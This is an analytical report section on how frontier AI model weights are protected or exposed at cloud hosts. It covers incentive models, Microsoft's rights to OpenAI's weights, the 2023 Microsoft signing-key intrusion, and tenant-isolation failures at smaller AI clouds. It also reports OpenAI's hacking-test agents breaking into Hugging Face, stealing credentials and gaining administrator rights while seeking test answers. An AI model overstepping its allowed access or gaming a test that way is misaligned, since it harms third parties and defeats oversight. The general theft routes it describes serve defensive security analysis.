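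Having two hosts may only slightly reduce a developer's incentive to protect its model. In the example with risks of 1, 2 and 5 percent, there is a 6.9 percent chance each year that at least one host loses the model, so the developer's own precautions lose 6.9 percent of their value if attempts are independent. They lose all of it if the attacker picks the weakest target. A developer that blames weak hosts for its own low spending therefore needs to show that it faces attackers who pick the weakest target, or that it has a great many hosts.

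In the model, one firm's investment can also lead another to invest, because an airline that is sure the other will screen has reason to screen too. *You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) extends the analysis to parties that differ and gives conditions under which investment by some leads the rest to invest. A large host that improved its security in a way others could check might have this effect, although a host with very little to lose could still decline to invest.

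### Who bears the loss

When a model is stolen from its host, the developer loses the advantage it paid for in training. The host may lose the developer's business and have to pay damages, but it keeps its data centres and its other customers. The theft may also harm people who have no contract with either firm, such as the victims of a criminal who runs the stolen copy. If outsiders would lose 480 in the example where the developer loses 100 and the host loses 20, the best failure probability would be 0.33 percent (2 divided by 600). Even the developer, which wanted 1 percent, would be spending too little, and neither firm has a financial reason to make up the difference.

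If a theft also damaged the host's reputation and cost it 40 in cloud business, the host would choose a failure probability of 1 in 60, or about 1.7 percent, which is also the best level for the two firms jointly. But the host loses that business only if customers learn of the theft and know which firm was responsible. If they find out half the time, the expected loss of business is 20, and the host chooses 2.5 percent. Some thefts may never be discovered, because a thief who copies weights leaves the originals in place.

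Fireworks AI had two breaches in October 2026. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) reports that the first affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts. Inc. Russia reports that Fireworks' statement listed model weights among the compromised data. The second breach began at a cloud provider that Fireworks was renting from. Greig's *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (2026) reports that the attackers used that provider to reach Fireworks' development machines and took more customer data.

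Fireworks' customers suffered much of the immediate harm. Notion, which makes workplace software, told [its users] that it had cut its connection to Fireworks, deleted its data there and switched off a feature that depended on the service, according to Greig. Uber was notifying nearly 150,000 drivers that thieves had taken their personal data, Inc. Russia reports. Fireworks lost business too, as both Notion and Cursor moved work elsewhere. Yet Claims Journal reports that Fireworks was discussing new funding at a valuation of $30 billion to $40 billion, up from $17.5 billion in July. The talks may have started before investors knew the full story and may end at a lower valuation, so they are weak evidence that investors don't mind. Neither Claims Journal nor Greig names the cloud provider where the second breach began, and the provider's other customers can hardly punish it if they don't know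 which company it is.

Making the firm at fault pay for the damage would correct the incentive in theory, but Kunreuther and Heal point out that establishing fault can be slow and expensive. After a bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988, experts needed many months to work out which bag had contained it and where the bag had come from. The source of a stolen model may be even harder to trace, because every holder can have an identical file unless the developer has marked each copy differently.

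If a host had to compensate the developer in full for every theft, whatever the cause, the developer would have no financial reason to guard its own copy, and a thief needs only one poorly guarded copy. Varian concludes that the weakest-link case calls for a negligence rule instead. Under that rule, a court sets a standard of care, and a firm pays for the other's loss only if it fell short. If each firm expects the other to meet the standard, it has reason to meet it too, and no reason to exceed it. Setting the right standard for a firm that hosts frontier models would still require a difficult technical judgement from the court.

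A developer can also refuse to send its weights to a host whose security falls short. Kunreuther and Heal suggest a similar remedy for airlines, whose trade association could require members to screen their bags and let them refuse bags transferred from airlines that don't. In the example with risks of 1, 2 and 5 percent, refusing the worst host lowers the yearly risk from 7.8 to 3.0 percent, but the developer must then find processors elsewhere.

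## Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models

A developer that distrusts a host can usually move its models elsewhere, but OpenAI can't cut off Microsoft this way. Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models on Azure and also has a licence to use them in its own products through 2032. Even if OpenAI moved all its work to another provider, such as Amazon, Microsoft would still have the right to run the models itself, which requires the weights.

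The companies have published only short summaries of their current agreement, so it is harder to establish exactly what Microsoft may demand. Some older evidence came out in court when Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, sued it for abandoning its non-profit purpose and sued Microsoft for helping. The exhibits included the two companies' 2019 contract and many private messages. In May 2026 a federal court dismissed Musk's claims after the jury found that he had sued too late, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The dismissal therefore doesn't settle what the licence covers.

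### The licence before 2025

In July 2019, Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI. OpenAI announced that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" to cover its costs, with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Under the companies' contract, AGI (artificial general intelligence) means a highly autonomous system that does better than people at most work of economic value, according to The Verge's *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) explains that Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would end if OpenAI reached AGI.

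At this stage, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman told Fortune (2019) that the company had "the option but not the obligation to license any given technology". He was defending the deal against the charge that it betrayed OpenAI's anti-corporate philosophy, so he had a reason to stress the company's freedom.

OpenAI first made major use of the option with GPT-3. Microsoft announced an exclusive licence to the model in September 2020, but OpenAI continued to sell access through its own API, the interface through which other companies' programs send requests (InfoQ, *Microsoft Obtains Exclusive License for GPT-3 AI Model*, 2020). Musk publicly complained that Microsoft had essentially captured OpenAI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, defended the deal in a text message to him that October: "We gave MSFT a copy of GPT-3 to use in their own products" (Exhibit 105 in The Verge's *All the evidence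 revealed so far in Musk v. Altman*, 2026).

Altman's message is the clearest public evidence that Microsoft has held an OpenAI model itself. "Copy" isn't a technical term, but in the same sentence Altman contrasts it with the API access that OpenAI would continue to offer everyone else. He very likely meant the weights and the software to run them.

Microsoft's access grew with its later investments. Its three deals with OpenAI gave it an exclusive licence to develop commercial products from OpenAI's technology, alongside OpenAI's own right to do so. Microsoft also gained the right to place 20 full-time employees inside OpenAI, and in future it may place one for every ten people OpenAI employs. These details come from court testimony in Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v Altman day 9 Microsoft OpenAI witnesses defend evolving partnership* (2026). If OpenAI had 3,000 employees, Microsoft could place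 300. Even without access to the weights, they could learn how OpenAI builds its models, which a copy of the weights doesn't fully reveal.

The limit at AGI also changed. Under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. A system that could do almost any job wouldn't count as AGI if it couldn't earn that much. Willison quotes the definition from a report by The Information, which relied on documents OpenAI had given to investors.

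In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired Altman, who returned within days. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, reassured customers by saying, "We have all the IP [intellectual property] rights and all the capability." He explained in court that products such as Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, would keep working whatever happened at OpenAI, The American Bazaar reports. Nadella had also described Microsoft as below, above and around OpenAI. He testified that this referred to the technology, according to Courthouse News.

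Waters (2026) reports in *Nadella's Courtroom Defense Highlights Microsoft's Deep Stake in OpenAI* that Nadella maintained the agreements gave Microsoft broad access to OpenAI's technology but no operational control over the company. Musk's lawyers disputed this distinction, which was important to their case but matters less for the security of the weights. A company that can promise to keep serving a model even if the developer collapses must have a working copy or be able to get one.

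### The October 2025 clause on weights

In January 2025, Microsoft said it had rights to "OpenAI IP (inclusive of model and infrastructure)" for use in products like Copilot for the duration of its contract, which runs through 2030. The statement didn't mention weights, but "model" must include them, because Copilot couldn't answer questions with the architecture alone. Microsoft also gave up some of its exclusive rights to supply new computing capacity, but kept a right of first refusal. It allowed OpenAI to build more capacity of its own, mainly for research and training.

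The terms that OpenAI (2025) published on 28 October extend Microsoft's rights to models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". Microsoft's rights to research IP last until an independent panel of experts verifies that OpenAI has reached AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first. OpenAI defines research IP as the confidential methods used to develop its models and systems. The definition includes models meant only for internal deployment or research, but excludes model architecture, weights, inference code, fine-tuning code and anything related to data centres.

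Microsoft keeps its rights to the weights, even though they are on the list of exclusions. The list only excludes them from Research IP, the category with the earlier end date, and the sentence ends, "and Microsoft retains these non-Research IP rights." Lockwood, in notes on the announcement, calls the terms unclear and asks whether Microsoft keeps rights to both kinds of IP on different terms. It does, since Microsoft can't "retain" rights it doesn't have. OpenAI gives no separate end date for the rights to weights, but 2032 is the natural reading, because a licence to a model is of little use without its weights.

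It is less clear how long Microsoft's rights last for the weights of models that OpenAI keeps for internal use. The list of exclusions from research IP begins with "Beyond that", right after the statement that internal-only models are research IP. This suggests that the weights of those models are research IP too, so Microsoft's rights to them end in 2030 or at AGI. If the exclusion of weights also covers internal-only models, Microsoft's rights to those weights presumably last longer. Either way, as of October 2025, OpenAI couldn't put a model beyond Microsoft's rights simply by not releasing it.

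The October terms also allow Microsoft to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If it uses OpenAI's IP to do so before anyone has declared AGI, its models must stay under a compute limit, which OpenAI describes as significantly larger than the systems that train today's leading models. The January terms had mentioned using OpenAI's IP only in products. The October terms gave Microsoft's own model builders a reason to work with OpenAI's technology, and a copy of a model is harder to guard when more teams use it. It is not publicly known whether Microsoft gives those teams access to OpenAI's weights.

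### What changed in April 2026

In February 2026, OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon. In a joint statement with Microsoft, OpenAI (2026) confirmed that Microsoft kept its "exclusive license and access" to IP across OpenAI's models and products, and that the definition of AGI and the process for verifying it had not changed. Stateless API requests, which each contain everything the model needs to respond, would still run only on Azure, even if they came through the partnership with Amazon. Amazon could therefore help sell this kind of access without having the weights on its machines.

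That arrangement lasted two months. Microsoft worried that selling OpenAI's products on Amazon's cloud, as OpenAI planned, might break OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*. Microsoft was considering legal action over OpenAI's $50 billion deal with Amazon, according to *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026), a Financial Times report carried by The Irish Times.

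On 27 April, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft published identical summaries of an amended agreement. Microsoft's licence to "OpenAI IP for models and products" still runs through 2032, but it is no longer exclusive. OpenAI may serve all its products from any cloud, though Azure remains the primary one and gets new products first, unless Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to" support them. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft no longer depend on OpenAI's technical progress. Willison infers from this change that the AGI clause no longer applies, and the Irish Times also reports that it has ended. The newspaper says Microsoft will have a non-exclusive licence "after 2032", but according to the companies' summaries, the licence is non-exclusive now and runs only through 2032.

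The April summary mentions neither weights nor research IP. Nothing indicates that Microsoft lost its right to the weights of models that OpenAI releases, since the end of exclusivity only lets other companies have rights too. Nadella told investors that Microsoft still had access to OpenAI's frontier models and agent products and planned to "fully exploit it", according to eWeek's *Nadella Says Microsoft Will 'Exploit' Its New OpenAI Deal*.

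OpenAI told The Irish Times that it had set up a "wind-down process to no longer transfer frontier research IP", except what Microsoft needs to commercialise the technology. If OpenAI still counts internal-only models as research IP, as it did in October, Microsoft should stop receiving models that OpenAI doesn't sell. This would reduce the risk considerably, because a developer's most capable model is often one it hasn't released yet. But the exception probably covers the weights and inference code of every model Microsoft offers, because Microsoft needs both to sell a model. OpenAI's statement also concerns future transfers, and neither company has announced that Microsoft will delete what it already has.

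The amendment also added a host. Malik (2026) reports in *Why Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Feels 'Very Good' About New OpenAI Deal* that by 29 April, Amazon was offering GPT-5.4 on its cloud and expected GPT-5.5 to follow. OpenAI can now bargain with its hosts, and it could leave Amazon if it lost confidence in Amazon's security. But it has placed its models with a second large firm without removing them from the first. Under the weakest-link rule, this makes the models less safe unless Amazon's protection is extremely good.

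### What is documented

Microsoft's position involves a right to use OpenAI's models, a right to receive their weights, possession of the weights, and the technical ability to reach them on Azure. The public evidence is much better for some of these than for others. They need to be considered separately because a company can have a right to use a model without having its weights, as every paying API customer does, and a firm that only rents out servers can store the weights without any right to use them.

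| Microsoft's position | Evidence | How well documented |
|---|---|---|
| Right to use the models | The companies' own summaries of 2025 and 2026 | Fully, through 2032 |
| Right to receive the weights | OpenAI lists weights among the IP to which Microsoft "retains" rights; the joint statement of February 2026 refers to "access" | Strongly implied; no published duty to deliver them |
| Actual possession | Altman's message about GPT-3; Microsoft sells OpenAI's models from its own servers | Direct for GPT-3; a safe inference for later models that Microsoft serves |
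| Technical ability of Microsoft's staff to reach weights on Azure | Microsoft owns the machines and runs the control plane | Not documented |

Microsoft has a right to receive the weights only if its licence requires OpenAI to hand them over, and a licence that permits copying doesn't always do that. OpenAI's promise to "no longer transfer" research IP shows that it had been transferring some, and it would be odd for Microsoft to have negotiated access to research but not to the models. But it isn't clear from the published terms how soon Microsoft gets a new model, or whether it can ask for one that OpenAI has finished but not released.

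The Irish Times refers to Microsoft selling access to ChatGPT "on its own servers". A server can't answer a request without the model's weights in memory, so Microsoft's machines must hold working copies of the later models it serves. This doesn't establish whether Microsoft also keeps a separate set of files it could use without OpenAI's help, although Nadella's assurances in 2023 suggest that it did at the time.

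Whether a Microsoft administrator could copy the weights depends on details missing from the partnership announcements, such as who has the encryption keys and whether anyone can log in to the serving machines. Microsoft might have locked its staff out almost completely, or hundreds of engineers might have access. The licence doesn't narrow this down, because Microsoft could use a model in all its products without letting any single employee read the files.

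### A dangerous model short of AGI

In 2023 Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes about the safety policies of AI companies, worried that OpenAI might have to share its models with Microsoft until it reached AGI. To count as AGI, a model had to outperform people at most economically valuable work. A model could be very good at hacking or at helping to design a pathogen and still be bad at most jobs, so OpenAI might have to share a model with Microsoft even if it considered the model too dangerous to share.

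The argument depends on OpenAI having a duty to share. Brockman's remark about the "option but not the obligation" is evidence against such a duty in 2019. It is weaker evidence for 2023, because Microsoft's investments had by then given it a much broader licence. Under the profit test reported for the 2023 agreement, the gap was wider than Stein-Perlman assumed, since even a system that outperformed people at most work could have stayed within Microsoft's rights until it could earn the required $100 billion.

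The October 2025 terms removed most of whatever protection the AGI limit had offered. Microsoft's rights to models would continue after AGI, so OpenAI could no longer withhold a model from Microsoft for being too capable. The phrase "appropriate safety guardrails" might allow OpenAI to hold back a dangerous model, or require Microsoft to run it with certain filters, but neither company has explained it. OpenAI attached the phrase to models built after AGI, so there is no published safeguard for a dangerous model short of AGI, which is the case Stein-Perlman had in mind.

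Since April 2026, whether Microsoft has rights to a dangerous OpenAI model probably depends on whether OpenAI sells it. If OpenAI judges a model too dangerous to release, the wind-down of research transfers should let it keep the model to itself, which meets a large part of the concern. If OpenAI releases a dangerous model with restrictions, Microsoft's licence covers it, because the licence includes models and products and has no published exception for dangerous ones. OpenAI's restrictions on its own customers wouldn't automatically bind Microsoft. The full contract may well contain safety terms that the companies' public summaries omit.

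Sharing a model with Microsoft is also far less drastic than publishing it. Microsoft employs many more security staff than OpenAI and has a business reason to avoid being blamed for a disaster. Stein-Perlman's concern is strongest if Microsoft guards the weights less well than OpenAI does or deploys a model before OpenAI thinks it is ready. There is some evidence that Microsoft has deployed a model too early in this sense.

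### The Deployment Safety Board

OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to review new models for major risks before either company released them. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times that in late 2022 Microsoft had tested a new version of its Bing search engine, which used an unreleased version of GPT-4, in India without waiting for the board's approval. Microsoft first denied that the tests had involved GPT-4. It later confirmed that some of the results had come from an early version of the model and that the board had not reviewed the tests beforehand.

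The test took place months before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, so Microsoft was able to put an unreleased model in front of the public before the joint board had approved it. Microsoft had enough control over a running copy that it was technically able to use the model without the board's approval. This doesn't prove that Microsoft had its own set of the model's files, since OpenAI's staff may have helped run the model on Azure. If OpenAI had held the only key needed to load the model, Microsoft would have needed OpenAI's help to run the test.

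OpenAI's own leaders also disagreed about when a model needed review. Mira Murati, its former chief technology officer, claimed in testimony in the Musk case that Altman had said GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of the model, did not need a deployment review, according to Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*. If OpenAI, which set up the board with Microsoft, was unsure when to use it, the India test looks more like a weakness in the arrangement than the carelessness of one team at Microsoft.

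The board would do little to prevent theft even if it worked perfectly, because it only decides whether the public may use a model, and the weights need protection as soon as training produces them. In the Indian case, a review in early 2023 would have come after GPT-4 was already running for Microsoft's users. A joint body could help protect the weights if it had to approve each transfer to a new holder and could inspect that holder's security first. Neither company has described the board as having this role.

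### Microsoft as guard and holder

In April 2026, the companies also agreed to work more closely on security. Through a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber, OpenAI gives Microsoft its most capable models for defensive work, such as finding software flaws before attackers do. In return, Microsoft has committed its entire cybersecurity team to protecting OpenAI's models, infrastructure and shared customers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new Trusted Access program gives Microsoft its most capable models*. The companies also cite the Secure Future Initiative, Microsoft's programme to improve its own security.

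"Access" in this agreement's name probably means permission to use the models. Microsoft's security staff need a model's answers, which they can get without handling the weights. The agreement therefore gives little evidence about whether Microsoft has the weights.

Microsoft's side of the agreement matters more for the security of the weights. Its security staff can look for intruders in the buildings and the control plane, which OpenAI can't do, and compare what they find with attacks on other customers. If they share their findings, OpenAI may learn of a theft in time to stop it. Otherwise, OpenAI would have to rely on whatever records Microsoft chose to show it.

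Microsoft also has more to lose from a theft than an ordinary host, because it owned roughly 27 percent of OpenAI in October 2025, a stake then worth about $135 billion. In the earlier invented example, a theft costs the developer 100 and the host 20, and the host accepts a 5 percent chance of failure. A 1.7 percent chance (2 divided by 120) would be best for the two firms together, counting both firms' losses and spending on protection. If the host also owned 27 percent of the developer, a theft would cost it 47, and it would accept only about a 2.1 percent chance. That is close to the joint optimum and requires no promise in a contract. The real effect may be smaller, since a theft that nobody discovers wouldn't lower the value of the shares.

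The arrangement also creates risks. More people at Microsoft may need to see sensitive logs or work on systems close to the weights, which gives attackers more useful accounts to steal. If one team helps to protect both Microsoft's copies and OpenAI's, its mistakes can expose both. Security therefore depends heavily on the team's skill, and Microsoft has had serious breaches by state-backed hackers. The announcement commits Microsoft to an effort, but The Decoder reports no security level that Microsoft must reach and no outside check on whether it does.

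### GPT-6 Astra on two clouds

OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 as its first model at the Critical level for cyber capabilities, the highest level on its scale. It offers the model through its own services and through Azure and Amazon Bedrock. Astra is therefore close to the case that worried Stein-Perlman, in which a developer considers a model dangerous in one field but still sells it through other firms.

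OpenAI has announced that the public version of Astra refuses advanced cyber requests and that only a small group can use the model's full cyber abilities. These limits don't bind someone who steals the weights from a host, so a theft does more damage the more a developer relies on such limits to make a dangerous model safe to sell.

Microsoft has the machines that OpenAI's models run on and a licence to the models themselves, so a published account of Astra's security would need to cover Microsoft's own uses of the model as well as the Azure service it sells. Amazon's public role is to host and sell the model. But if Astra follows Bedrock's normal arrangement, OpenAI can't enter the accounts that hold it and has to rely on AWS to notice a theft.

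The partnership announcements from January 2025 to April 2026 cover payments, end dates and exclusivity, but include no security standard that Microsoft must meet to hold the weights. A useful statement about Astra would specify the standard both hosts must meet, who checks it, and whether the model runs on the clouds' standard machines or on a separate, more closely guarded set. RAND suspected in 2024 that standard cloud service could not meet SL4, the level meant to stop ordinary operations by leading state-backed groups. Those groups have an obvious use for a model with Astra's hacking abilities.

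## How a host can become the point of loss

To steal a model from a host's data centres, a thief can recruit someone who works there, take over the system that controls who may use which machines, break in from another customer's machines, or tamper with the hardware or the building. The public evidence on these routes is uneven, since the most thorough investigation concerns stolen email and the most alarming claims come from anonymous interviews.

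### Staff with physical or administrative access

A technician in a data centre can attach a device to a running server and read the weights from its memory, even if the stored files are encrypted. *LLMs in Cloud* (Noor, Rafee and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model has to reload all its weights for each new piece of text it produces, so a thief with such a device wouldn't have to wait long. The technician could also attack the confidential-computing hardware that is supposed to hide the weights.

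An administrator with enough rights in the control plane could do similar damage remotely by copying stored files, saving a snapshot of a running machine or giving himself permission to use a key. In 2026 SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and data centres, tested 25 smaller AI clouds, often called neoclouds. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) reports that at one of them, a single key belonging to the provider gave full control of every machine in the customer's cluster without a password. Anyone who held or stole that key could have read whatever the customer kept there.

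Frontier developers usually rent whole servers and limit the cloud provider's staff to read-only access, according to Nanos and colleagues. This limit protects against sabotage better than theft, because a thief only needs to read the weights. It protects the weights from theft only if staff cannot read the machines and storage that hold them.

The host is most likely to notice if one of its own employees is dishonest. A developer that runs its own software on rented machines can see who logs in to them, but not whether the provider's underlying software copies the model. The developer may see a server go offline while someone tampers with it, but servers often go offline for ordinary reasons. On Amazon Bedrock, the developer can't see these logins or outages at all. Relying on the host to watch its own staff doesn't protect the model if the host's executives ordered the theft.

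In at least one insider case, a former Google engineer stole AI trade secrets and passed them to Chinese firms, as *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) notes. The report doesn't claim that he took weights, and the case reflects on both developers and hosts because Google is both. *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (American Security Project, 2026) cites a survey in which 61 percent of professionals called physical security a leading threat to US data centres, up from 40 percent in 2024. The survey measures concern rather than the frequency of break-ins.

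### The stolen Microsoft key

When someone signs in to a cloud provider, the provider's identity system issues a token, a digital pass that it signs with a secret key. Other services check the signature and let the user in. A thief who has the signing key can make valid tokens for other people without knowing their passwords. If he can pose as the developer's administrator, the storage service will give him the model's weights. Encrypting the weights doesn't help if the administrator's account can also use the decryption key.

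In May 2023, hackers used a key of this kind to read email on Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service. The main account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US body of officials and private experts that investigated major hacks. The review found that the hackers, whom Microsoft calls Storm-0558 and investigators link to the Chinese state, got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. They downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

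Microsoft had created the key in 2016 to sign tokens for consumer accounts and had meant to retire it in March 2021. Its engineers replaced such keys by hand but stopped in 2021 after the process contributed to a major outage. Microsoft had no automatic alert for old keys that still worked. The key should have opened only consumer mailboxes, but because of a separate flaw, the email systems of companies and governments accepted its tokens too. With the key and this flaw, the hackers could access essentially any Exchange Online account in the world.

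The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did. Its security team had written a rule, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", that flagged unusual access to mailboxes. The rule used detailed logs that Microsoft provided at the time only with a more expensive licence. The British victims didn't have these logs, which made it harder for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre to check what Microsoft told it about earlier activity. Microsoft could identify most of the other victims only after the State Department called.

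When the Cyber Safety Review Board finished its review, nine months after the hack was discovered, Microsoft still didn't know how the hackers had obtained the key. It had drawn up 46 hypotheses, including theft by an insider when the key was created. In September 2023 it said the key had most probably leaked in a file saved after a software crash. Microsoft soon realised that it had no evidence the file had contained the key, but it didn't correct the statement until March 2024. By then it no longer had the logs that might have settled the question, and it may never have kept them.

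The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture "was inadequate and requires an overhaul". It based this partly on a comparison with other large clouds. Where possible, Google kept a record of the tokens it issued so that it could reject forged ones. AWS had its customers' programs sign each request separately, so there was no general-purpose token to steal. The board interviewed 20 organisations and had Microsoft's full cooperation, but its descriptions of Google's and AWS's systems came from those companies. The descriptions are good evidence that better designs existed, but weaker evidence of how well those designs worked.

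The failure was at the provider's level, which is the important point for a developer with weights in the cloud. None of the 22 organisations had let the hackers in by misconfiguring its own systems. Spreading weights over twenty regions does not protect a developer against this kind of attack if the same identity system controls access to all of them.

It is unclear whether the 2016 key could have opened a store of model weights. Wiz, a cloud security company, concluded that the key could sign tokens for many more types of application than Microsoft had first reported. But a well-run weight store would also require other credentials and restrict which machines can connect, and neither Wiz nor the board tested such a store.

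The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended that providers log all access to customers' business data, including access by their own staff, and give customers these logs for free. It also recommended keeping records of access to signing keys while a key is in use and for at least two years afterward. A developer with the same kind of log for its weight files could set its own alarms, as the State Department did. But the log wouldn't record a copy made directly from a server's memory.

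### Microsoft's security since the review

In January 2024, before the Cyber Safety Review Board had finished its review, Microsoft disclosed another intrusion, in which a group that the US government attributes to Russia's foreign intelligence service had read highly sensitive corporate email. Two months later Microsoft said the group had also reached some of its source code and internal systems. These systems are closer than customers' mailboxes to the places where a company might keep a model, although the board's short account of the incident doesn't mention weights.

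Microsoft started its security programme, the Secure Future Initiative, in November 2023. It put the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers on the work for 11 months, according to Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025). Joyce, who had served on the board, wrote in *Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024) that he had seen Microsoft make a significant effort to improve its foundations. Thurrott's *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report* is more sceptical, because Microsoft didn't halt work on its main software platforms as it had in a 2002 security drive. The board had advised Microsoft to consider delaying new features until security improved substantially.

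Microsoft's *Securing our future* (July 2026) gives the latest figures. Phishing-resistant login methods now protect 99.97 percent of user-device pairs. Microsoft has separated credentials across its internal boundaries in 98.7 percent of cases, revoked public access to more than 732,000 resources and shut down 1.4 million unused applications. It has also blocked 83 percent of its software build pipelines from using unapproved sources of outside code.

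These would be large improvements for any company, but averages are a poor measure of protection against an attack that needs only one gap. Even at 99.97 percent, 300 out of every million pairs lack the protection, and the intruders in 2023 needed one old key. The risk depends heavily on whether the exceptions are harmless test accounts or Azure administrators. Microsoft, which chose the targets and measured the results itself, says in its *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) that three objectives have reached their target, three are nearly complete and twelve have made significant progress.

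Its summary also mentions hardware protection for cryptographic keys in Azure's AI systems, which could help a developer that stores encrypted weights there. Neither the announcement nor the summary gives figures specific to model weights, such as how many employees could reach a machine that serves them.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills took over part of the control plane at Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets. Nanos and colleagues recount that the agents broke in on 9 July through the service that displays datasets, stole credentials and source code, and had administrator rights on several clusters of machines by 11 July. The agents were looking for the answers to their test, which were in Hugging Face's production database.

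Administrator rights on a cluster usually give access to whatever its machines can read. If those machines had served a secret model, OpenAI's agents could have reached its weights two days after the break-in. Hugging Face had no rule on the cluster to reject programs that asked for special privileges, an ordinary precaution that might have slowed the agents down. But Hugging Face noticed the intrusion itself and contained it on 13 July, about a week before OpenAI connected the intrusion with its own agents.

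### Failed isolation at smaller AI clouds

A thief can also rent machines from the developer's host and try to break through the barriers between customers, or tenants. Some clouds separate customers only by containers, which share one operating system. Virtual machines give each customer a separate operating system and are harder to break out of. A thief who takes control of a machine that serves another customer's model can read the weights from its memory. The host can notice unusual traffic between customers. The developer may notice strange programs on its own machines, but not an intruder who has taken over the software layer beneath them.

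From April to July 2026, Nanos and colleagues tested 32 clusters from the 25 clouds. They had an ordinary customer's access and used public descriptions of known flaws, some more than three years old, with help from commercial and open AI models. They looked for outdated software and wrong settings and didn't develop any new attacks.

| What failed | What the testers could reach |
|---|---|
| A monitoring dashboard used an access key with rights to every customer's records | Activity logs and performance data for all the provider's customers |
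| One provider left a default network setting active | The names of 532 machines and connections, including other customers' |
| Another provider put every machine in a shared network group | 80 machines on the network, although the testers had rented four |
| Customers shared the software that manages a cluster, and it was more than two years out of date | The ability to run programs in another customer's environment |
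| Several providers ran outdated container software | Full control of the virtual machine under the container |

The data exposed in these tests belonged to banks, telephone companies, universities, AI labs and, in one case, a national intelligence agency. Much of it was metadata, such as project names and processor usage, which can still help a thief identify the machines serving a model. When the testers ran programs across the boundary between customers, they used only two accounts of their own, so they demonstrated the method without taking anyone's data. In the container tests, they didn't try to break out of the virtual machine.

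One neighbour in the badly separated cluster was a company that serves open-weight models to the public. A thief would have gained nothing by stealing the weights, which were already public, but could have read the customers' prompts and possibly altered the answers. Noor and colleagues describe a related weakness, in which customers who share a model's short-term memory can learn about each other's prompts, though this doesn't reveal the model itself.

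SemiAnalysis doesn't name the providers with the serious failures. It gave them 90 days to fix the problems, and in every case it either received written confirmation of a fix or checked the fix itself. This is a responsible way to report flaws, but without the names, outsiders can't tell whether a frontier developer uses any of these clouds. Nanos and colleagues also don't say how many providers had each failure, so despite the title, their results don't support a claim like "most small clouds fail to isolate customers".

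The sample has limits too. *ClusterMAX™ 2.0* (Nanos, Nishball and Shen, 2025) rated 84 providers and tracked 209, so the 25 in this sample are about 12 percent of those tracked. The providers supplied the clusters knowing that a reviewer would use them. This should have encouraged them to be careful, but one blamed its missing security key on the rush to deliver the test machines. SemiAnalysis also sells research on these companies and promotes its own testing tool, so it benefits from striking findings. Its findings are easier to believe because it relied on known flaws, which other customers can check for themselves.

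Frontier developers avoid some of these failures because they rent whole servers. OpenAI and Anthropic both rent from smaller AI clouds, according to Nanos and colleagues. A developer that rents a whole server doesn't share it with other customers' containers, but it may still share the network, the storage and the monitoring system. The network and dashboard failures in the table are therefore more relevant to frontier weights than the container escapes.

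Staff shortages may explain part of the problem. The research firm Omdia studied 50 smaller AI clouds and found that 43 percent were looking for network engineers and security specialists to fill urgent gaps, according to BizTechReports' *Neoclouds not ready for AI networking* (2026). The word "urgent" suggests that some are operating without people they need, not just hiring because they are growing.

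### Tampered hardware and buildings

An attacker who tampers with a part before it reaches the data centre doesn't need to break in later. Harris and Harris are most concerned about the baseboard management controller, a small chip that monitors a server's temperature, power and memory. It runs even when the server is off and has access beneath the operating system. ASPEED, a Taiwanese company, makes about 70 percent of these chips. If a foreign intelligence service altered them at the factory, it could gain hidden access to many servers at once. Harris and Harris expect China to target ASPEED but present no evidence that it has succeeded.

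Network cards create a similar risk even if no one tampers with them at the factory. Some of Nvidia's BlueField cards contain a small computer that controls the barriers between customers. When a host wipes a server for its next customer, the software on the card stays in place unless the host wipes that too. A customer who can reach the card's computer could alter its software and leave the changes for whoever rents the machine next. Nanos and colleagues checked only a handful of providers for this and found at least one machine where a customer could reach the card's computer.

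A developer is unlikely to notice either kind of tampering, because it rarely sees the hardware. The host can inspect deliveries and reinstall the software on chips and cards. Harris and Harris quote a former intelligence official who said that inspection was not enough, and that only control of the whole supply chain, from the minerals to the installation, would guarantee safety. Practically no existing data centre would meet that standard, so it is more useful as a warning about the strongest attackers than as a requirement for hosts.

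Buildings can also leak information through their equipment's power use, radio emissions and sounds. Someone showed Harris and Harris an attack that revealed a small AI model's architecture from its hardware's power consumption. That is much less information than a terabyte of weights. Harris and Harris consider it plausible that some states can steal weights directly through such signals, but the publishers removed the supporting passage from the public version.

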